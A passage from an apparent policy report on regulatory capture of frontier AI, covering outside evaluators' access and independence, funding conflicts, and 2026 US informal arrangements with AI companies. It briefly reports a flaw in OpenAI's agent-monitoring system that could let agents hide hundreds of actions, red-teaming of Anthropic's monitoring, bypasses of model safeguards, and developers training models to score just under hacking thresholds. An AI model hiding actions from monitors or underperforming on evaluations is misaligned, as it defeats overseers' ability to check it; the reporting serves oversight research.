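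These are sensible subjects, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and wanted to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged the agreed scope was narrower. A truthful report on one training run could falsely reassure the public if the company's worst problems occurred in a different run.

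Talking with employees can help an evaluator discover what it failed to ask. But if someone outside OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious complaint would therefore have to make it with OpenAI's knowledge. Three safety researchers said these terms make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. They may resent the company, but they had also seen how it dealt with evaluators. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

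Redactions can weaken a report even when they leave its conclusions intact. Anthropic can make METR remove only information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR had already assessed redactions in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) examined five redactions, four of them labelled as intellectual property, and noted that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It judged that revealing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

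Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons, which are among the gravest dangers, but it needs the company's approval before it can publish. Anthropic says it will consider relaxing the terms afterwards.

OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The November agreement lets Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions,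 and it bars OpenAI from removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers will have to guess the reason for it.

A report that appears after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it. The summer exercise at OpenAI ended on 11 August, and the evaluators published their summary ten weeks later, on 22 October. OpenAI had a good reason to want some delay, since attackers could have used the flaws before its engineers fixed them. A company could use the same reason to postpone an embarrassing report until it has replaced the model.

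An evaluator usually hopes for more work from the company it evaluates. Suppose a consulting firm expects $5 million a year in profit from an AI company for four more years, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing all of it from 10 to 40 per cent. The harsh report would cost the firm $6 million on average. Softening the report, with a 5 per cent risk of a $50 million scandal, would cost it only $2.5 million on average. A nonprofit that takes no fee has less to lose, but it still needs access to the company's models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

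### Is METR tied to Anthropic?

Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator in his September essay. Two days later, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR could not afford to harm Anthropic. According to Bass (2026), the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7.7 billion, into his foundation, Good Ventures. Bass wrote that these shares made up most of the foundation's portfolio and that the foundation's money supported METR, so METR was in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

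Parts of this are true. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first big funding round lists Moskovitz among the investors, and he has said that his shares are now entirely in his foundation. Their value is less certain. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the holding was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent is $7.7 billion, so Bass seems to have used the top of the range. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists assets of $10.1 billion but reports its private investments as a group, without naming Anthropic, so it cannot be used to confirm that Anthropic shares are most of the portfolio.

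The link from the foundation to METR is weaker. METR's published list of main supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker closely associated with Good Ventures. It does include pooled funds, which can pass on money from donors not on the list. METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, and its rules forbid donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. Bass's claim about the payroll is therefore wrong if he meant it literally. But Anthropic and other developers give METR free use of their models for testing.

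Two other investors have a more direct connection. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took part in it. METR lists support from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Tallinn. The 2021 investments do not show what either man owns now, and both have funded many other organisations. Still, METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies does not cover investors in those companies.

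The personal connections are easier to establish. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's staff includes former Anthropic employees. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Protos adds that Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, though that matters for METR only if the grant-maker's money reaches it.

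METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published both its original review and an updated one. METR also reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that wanted to protect the company could have kept quiet about both, but it might also publish moderate criticism to look independent. To rule that out, evaluators with no ties to either organisation would have to examine the same evidence and see whether they reached harsher conclusions.

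Bass's second accusation does not fit easily with his first. He says METR belongs to a network that exaggerates the danger of AI, which brings Anthropic publicity and perhaps favourable regulation. Taken together, the accusations mean that a lenient review would show METR was protecting Anthropic and an alarming one would show it was promoting Anthropic's message, so no review could count in METR's favour. Bass would need to say in advance what an independent evaluator would write, which is close to the standard Carpenter and Moss set for claims of capture.

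### Money and shared beliefs

Financial dependence and shared beliefs can both distort an evaluation. An evaluator that needs a company's money has reason to please the company even when they disagree, while one that shares the company's beliefs may overlook the same things the company does, even if it is willing to lose the money. METR's researchers and many of Anthropic's worry most about AI that escapes human control. They could disagree sharply about whether Claude is safe in that respect and still agree that this is the question to ask. An evaluator more concerned with privacy or consumer protection might spend the same time investigating something else.

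Shared beliefs matter more when an evaluator has to rely on judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned that talk of auditing AI companies was getting ahead of the science. She noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to seize control. Unlike accountants checking a bank balance, evaluators of frontier models have to decide how far ambiguous tests should reassure them.

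Pooled or public funding could reduce financial dependence, but it would not change anyone's beliefs. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests a better way to address those beliefs, which is to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI partly does this by using four assessors, but each is answering a different question, so they will have few chances to contradict one another.

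The forum has also written a detailed standard for independence, known as AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) lists its gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard is also lenient about family and friends, lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who could comply with the standard even though his sister runs the company he is checking and offers him a job during the evaluation. The example does not show that any real evaluator with such serious conflicts has complied.

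### When bond issuers paid for their ratings

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known example of evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks that sold the bonds. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from complex securities, many of them built from home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

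Issuers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Suppose three honest agencies each have a 30 per cent chance of overrating a certain bond, and their errors are independent. An issuer that consults all three has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one inflated rating.

Many banks and regulators that earned no rating fees also failed to foresee that house prices would fall across the whole country, so the failure of 2008 does not prove that payment corrupted the ratings. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, because Moody's began charging issuers several years before Standard & Poor's did. The accounting scholars John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the grades the two agencies gave to the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974,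 its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits Accenture better than METR, which accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates, but it is imperfect even for Accenture. Banking rules let a bank hold less capital against highly rated securities, so a top rating was worth money whether or not investors believed it. No law yet gives a frontier developer a similar reward for a favourable evaluation. METR also publishes its reasoning at some length, which gives outsiders more to criticise than a three-letter rating does.

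In one respect, AI evaluators are harder to keep honest than credit rating agencies, because there are fewer results to check them against. A rating agency grades thousands of bonds, and anyone can eventually count how many defaulted. An AI evaluator may assess only a few frontier models a year for dangers that have never materialised, so it could be far too lenient for a decade and still have an excellent reputation.

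### Who should choose the evaluators?

If companies choose their evaluators badly or selfishly, someone else could make the choice. Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test every frontier model itself, so no developer could shop for a lenient evaluator. The body would be based on FINRA, which works this way for American brokerage firms, almost all of which must belong to it.

FINRA has two advantages that an AI body would lack. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually risk offending any one of them. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would supply 20 per cent of its budget. FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its rules, and Congress has created nothing comparable for frontier AI. FINRA has still made serious mistakes. Its own review in 2009 found that it and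 its predecessor had missed several warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. Staff had doubted that they had authority over the products he sold, which looks more like excessive caution than capture.

David Sacks objects to evaluators policing companies that trail the frontier. His objection would be strongest if an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen for itself later judged Anthropic's competitors. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by limiting oversight to the largest developers and having officials appoint the evaluators. These changes would not resolve his other complaint, about delay, because a single slow evaluator could still hold up every company at the frontier.

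The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed competition instead in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients caused too much harm.

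That threat works only if the government can tell which regulators are failing. It could compare two regulators of self-driving cars within months by counting crashes. But suppose a strict AI regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year, and a lax one lets it rise to 1 per cent. The strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would still know very little about which regulator was stricter, but the companies would have noticed long before then which one was easier to satisfy.

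Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system of private governance. The government would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. This protection gives companies a reason to accept inspection without a law requiring it. But it also makes a certificate valuable, as banking rules did for a top credit rating, so companies would have more to gain from a lenient certifier. Ball wants the government to re-examine the private bodies regularly and revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. If revocation also ended the legal protection of every developer the body had certified, developers would have reason to avoid the most careless certifiers. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice the carelessness, and a shortage of that expertise was the reason for using private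 bodies.

However governments choose evaluators, someone has to decide what a model must do to pass, and in Europe technical committees do much of that work. A company that follows an official European standard under the AI Act is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the main committee writing these standards worked for companies or consultancies. Some of them will have been the best-qualified people available. But employers generally pay for the time their staff spend on such committees, and a small charity can rarely spare an engineer for several years of meetings.

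Companies that influence the standards can affect the result even when the evaluator is honest. If a committee approves a test that is too short to reveal a problem, the evaluator will apply it and pass the model. No committee has yet settled the rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. OpenAI said it was publishing its protocols partly to advance discussion of what the norms should be, and the people who write a standard will probably begin with existing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated those agreements with evaluators who needed the companies' permission to get in.

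## What changes when governments act through informal agreements?

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their evaluators' access in private, and in 2026 the US government dealt with both companies in much the same way. Officials had no federal law on frontier models to apply, so they relied on requests, letters to individual companies, an unpublished testing framework and a one-page pledge.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who set the terms | What the public can read | Who enforces it |
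|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models, June | Commerce Department, which lifted them after talks with Anthropic | Anthropic's statement and press reports of the letters | Commerce Department, with criminal and civil penalties |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June | White House offices and OpenAI | Statements from both sides | Nobody, officially |
| Framework for testing models before release, August | Federal agencies, working with developers | The order that called for it, but not the framework | Nobody, officially |
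| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | Meta's chief executive drafted it, and five other companies agreed | The one-page text and some later deadlines | Nobody, officially |

Officials can make informal agreements in days and change them as the technology changes, which is an advantage in a field where statutes go out of date quickly. But the same flexibility makes it easier for officials to do a company a favour or threaten one.

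### Favours and threats

Suppose a published rule lets the government hold back a model for up to two weeks if it fails certain tests. If a model fails and officials release it anyway, a rival or a journalist can point to the broken rule. Now suppose the tests and the time limit are secret. One company's model waits ten days and a similar model from another company waits sixty. Outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects a classified finding or a friendship with officials. An official can then help a company without a rule change that other people might notice.

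Stigler described companies seeking favours from the state. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the legal scholar Fred McChesney argued that politicians can also profit by threatening an industry with a costly rule and accepting donations or political support for not imposing it. He called this rent extraction. Companies are most exposed when they have spent heavily on something they cannot move or put to another use. A successful threat produces no rule, so a researcher who looked only at statutes might conclude that the industry had got its way.

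A finished model loses value as rivals catch up, so a company's investment in it is vulnerable to officials who can delay its release. If each week of delay costs the company $20 million, an official who can hold up the release for eight weeks can threaten it with a $160 million loss. The company has reason to accept any demand that costs less. A published two-week limit on delays would reduce that threat to $40 million. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that vets models could at first demand concessions that serve the public and later use the same power to restrict speech.

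Favours and extraction can be hard to tell apart. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. A critic could say that the companies had bought permission to make risky sales, or that officials had used the licences to extract money. The deal fits McChesney's theory only loosely, because the money was meant for the government and not for any politician's campaign.

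### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and officials would help choose those partners. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified process to measure their hacking ability. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a new law or existing statutory power.

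Ten days later, the administration used its existing power to control exports. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which applies export controls to a named company without a general rule. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and switched off both models for everyone.

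Officials gave their reasons anonymously in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. They said Anthropic took days to identify the new recipients. When Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, they saw another lapse and asked Trump to authorise the controls. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying the company had not withheld the name and had quickly cut off the Korean firm.

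One official said Anthropic had "dug their own grave" by not complying with a voluntary testing regime that agencies had until August to finish designing.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow method of getting past the safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said it had tested the safeguards with the government for weeks before the release. It supported giving officials the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

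The government's legal position was doubtful. Customers use these models remotely, and specialists quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said export regulations do not control remote access. But a threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it. Anthropic's models were back on the market after 19 days, sooner than if the company had sued and won in six weeks. Courts can move faster in an emergency, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

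The decision is difficult to assess under the two-part test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions did more harm than good, but officials may have known things about the models' users that the critics did not. The only industry influence on record is Amazon's warning. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to slow it down. The public would also want Amazon to report a security flaw, and officials said they had been considering sanctions for weeks. The evidence suggests that the government acted against a powerful company for reasons it barely explained, not that it had been captured.

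The government's reasons for lifting the controls were also unclear. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. According to DW, Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* interpreted these as what Anthropic had to promise to get back online. If the promises made the models safer, the public gained from the pressure. Rent extraction would require officials or their party to have gained something too, and no public record shows that they did. But without published test results, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious weakness or merely became more cooperative.

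The Spokesman-Review's sources add that Lutnick, who had been largely left out of the debate over Mythos, was now presenting himself as Anthropic's friend. Lutnick had signed the order, and was therefore also the person best placed to help the company escape it.

### Permission that nobody granted

Two weeks later, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the release to about 20 partners. OpenAI agreed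 to the request, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The wide release came on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's centre. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That may be legally correct, but a company cannot appeal a decision if the government denies making it. OpenAI also had good reason to treat a request as an order, because it had seen the government force a competitor's product off the market that same month.

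The administration treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but with only two cases and no written criteria, the difference is weak evidence of favouritism or anything else. Favouritism is one possible explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, while Anthropic had fought the administration over state laws and military contracts. However, OpenAI had also shown officials its model for about a month before the launch, while Anthropic had angered them over the list of Mythos users. OpenAI also faced restrictions it disliked despite the donation. Written criteria would help outsiders check whether officials had applied the same standard to both companies.

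Agencies reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 9 September, 28 groups ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still refusing to release it in early November.

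Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew exactly how the National Security Agency measured hacking ability could train its model to score just below the threshold. The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts. But the case for secrecy is much stronger for test questions than for the length of a review or a company's right to challenge the result. Under the June order, a small developer can ask whether its model qualifies, but it cannot plan for a review if it has never seen the terms. The secrecy could therefore become an entry barrier even if no large company requested it. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether one did, or whether the terms harm the public.

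Analysts who seldom agree about regulation have described the result in similar terms. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it a "licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's prediction that the June order would establish involuntary preapproval in practice. The best defence of the administration is that it faced models with new hacking abilities and had no statute designed for them. An ordinary rule could have taken more than a year to write, while OpenAI's restricted release lasted 13 days. The need for speed is a good reason to act before explaining, but it doesn't justify withholding the explanation once the emergency has passed.

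### The White House Accord

The companies had a much larger part in writing the next arrangement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner in September. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped recruit more companies. On 29 September, about a week after the dinner, Trump and executives from Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI).

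Each company promised four layers of oversight. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee responsibility for the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law, according to the text.

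On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and meet the January deadline with standards it wrote itself.

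Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. When he announced the task force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it had no stated role in enforcing the pledge. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but deception would be hard to prove against a company that had promised only to "aim" for something. Another vice chair, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, has suggested a harsher method. He thinks the government can restrain AI companies generally with the power it used against Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. If companies believe him, the pledge may have more force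 than its text suggests, but they will be trying to please officials rather than meet a known standard.

The accord comes closest of the year's informal arrangements to meeting the two-part test. Industry influence is unusually clear, since a chief executive wrote the first draft. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the accord. If the alternative was no federal oversight, the public has gained some outside auditing. If Congress would otherwise have passed something like the FRONTIER Act, and members are now waiting to see how the pledge works, the public may have lost a binding law, which would count as weakening capture.

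El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders had recently asked for it. Zuckerberg's draft pledge may therefore have given Trump a convenient way to pursue a policy he already favoured.

Better evidence should appear in early 2027. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so its report is due by mid-February. It will reportedly consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). If members of Congress cite the accord as a reason to delay a breach-reporting law they had previously supported, the case for capture will be stronger.

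The accord is not yet much of an entry barrier, because it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord could become a barrier if Congress later turned the six companies' standards into law without adjusting them for smaller developers.

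### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the company did not control the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label officials usually apply to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries.

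Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. According to Stan, Michael had by then ruled out the company's return to Pentagon work.

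A military buyer may choose its terms, and there is a serious argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armies use their equipment. But the Pentagon could have made that point by buying from someone else. By adding the designation, it also showed other developers what might happen to them if they refused its terms. This at most resembles rent extraction, because McChesney wrote about politicians who threaten companies for money or votes, and the Pentagon wanted contract terms. In both cases, a company gives something up because officials can impose a much larger loss.

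The dispute is strong evidence against the idea that large AI companies simply control the state. Anthropic was worth almost a trillion dollars when a single letter took its best models off the market. The dispute is weaker evidence that the industry as a whole lacks influence, because a government can punish one company while giving its competitors what they want. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the designation and benefited from Anthropic's exclusion, although its CEO, Sam Altman, publicly opposed the designation.

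Pressure also makes later evidence of capture harder to interpret. Anthropic may have signed the accord in September because it agreed with the text, or because it judged that refusing was unwise after losing an appeal four days earlier. Researchers usually treat a company's support for a policy as a clue to who benefits from it, but that clue is less reliable when officials can punish companies that object.

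### Officials with money in AI

Officials' own investments can also influence these decisions. David Sacks has faced the most detailed accusations. In November 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, The New York Times reported that he had 708 technology investments, personally or through his firm, Craft Ventures, and that at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, which recorded that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings. His government filings did not reveal how much the remaining stakes were worth. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and a spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

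Sacks left the post when his term as a temporary government employee ran out, but he remains an outside participant in the task force, according to Hindustan Times. His investments gave him a reason to oppose rules that burden start-ups, but he might have invested because he already believed that such companies should be free to grow. To show that the investments affected policy, a critic would need to identify a decision he influenced that officials without such investments would have made differently.

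Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped finance the super PAC network Leading the Future. That job gives the public a reason to want to know what he owns and which meetings he attends. It is not evidence that he still holds a stake in any AI company, and his experience may help him recognise a weak argument from an investor.

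American law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. One exemption generally covers up to $15,000 of shares in listed companies when the matter involves specific parties. These rules apply more clearly to a letter about Anthropic's models than to a broad policy on AI, so governing case by case should in principle make conflicts of interest easier to police. But to spot a conflict, outsiders have to know who took part in each decision, and the White House denies that there was a decision in the case of GPT-5.6.

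## What can make an AI regulator harder to capture?

Disclosing officials' investments deals with only one kind of influence. An official who owns no shares in AI companies may still depend on them for technical facts, computing power or a future job, and each needs a different remedy. AI regulators are too new to have tested most remedies, so much of the evidence comes from the regulation of medicines, oil drilling, finance and aviation. The comparison is limited because companies in those fields usually understand their products better than AI developers understand theirs.

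### Staff, computers and money

A regulator with its own engineers can repeat a company's tests, or notice that the company tested the wrong thing. Wei and colleagues see an urgent need to build this capacity in government and civil society. The engineers also need computing power. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that the main American suppliers of cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also sell products that an AI agency would have to oversee. A public computing centre would make the agency less dependent on them, but it would be expensive and would soon need new chips. The agency could also lose its engineers to better-paid jobs, and those who stayed might still see no reason to disagree with a company.

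Technical skill does little to prevent cultural capture. Many of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted remedies for it would mostly fail. Hiring people from varied backgrounds may help a little, because an accident investigator or a consumer lawyer is less likely than a former AI researcher to share the developers' view of which dangers matter.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates how funding can give an industry influence over its regulator. AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, then reports to companies on how it used their fees and whether it met its deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed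 their data. The fees also paid for reviewers who brought useful medicines to patients sooner.

Bargaining with AI companies over a regulator's funding seems more dangerous than taking their money. A legislature could instead set a compulsory levy in law and promise the companies nothing in return, so that no company could stop paying because it disliked a finding. If frontier developers earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, which is what Representative Obernolte thinks the American testing centre will eventually need.

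Politicians could still cut off the money. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so the bureau would not have to ask legislators for money every year. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

### Meetings, drafts and later jobs

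Publishing early drafts and records of officials' meetings addresses private lobbying by helping investigators work out who changed a rule, but it may not stop the change. Anyone could read the successive drafts of Europe's Code of Practice, yet Birhane and colleagues say each was weaker than the last. In Colorado, legislators removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments from the state's AI law. MacCleery (2026) reports in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked on these changes, and that a state senator complained on the Senate floor about their influence.

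Drafts at least show the direction in which a policy changed. The executive order of June 2026 asked developers for up to 30 days' early access to their models, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Politico called the reduction a victory for the industry. A list of officials' meetings between the two versions would help to test whether companies influenced it. Officials might also have decided for themselves that 90 days was too long for companies whose models go out of date in months.

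Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, and another had attended dinners that pushed the limits on gifts as far as possible. A third said that influence matters most before anyone has written a proposal, because the first draft determines what the law looks like. A useful disclosure rule would therefore cover the first outline of a policy and identify any text that a company supplied. However, companies might share less about security flaws if they expected officials to publish the conversation.

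Limits on the revolving door are meant to keep the hope of a future industry job from influencing regulators' decisions. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. AI Now Institute notes that he had promoted the development of near-copies of biologic medicines, of which Pfizer is a leading maker. His policy may well have been good for patients, but a longer wait before joining Pfizer would have given people less reason to question his motives.

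A waiting period before officials can return to industry makes it harder to hire the people an AI regulator most needs. An engineer who leaves a $700,000 job for two years at a $200,000 agency gives up $1 million. An unpaid one-year ban would raise that to $1.7 million, or $1.5 million if the government kept paying the agency salary during the ban. A cheaper rule would let former officials join a company but forbid them to deal with their old agency. That would stop them from using their contacts, but officials still in government could favor companies in the hope of being hired later. Applying either rule also requires knowledge of the industry, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which roles create a conflict.

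### A formal role for outsiders

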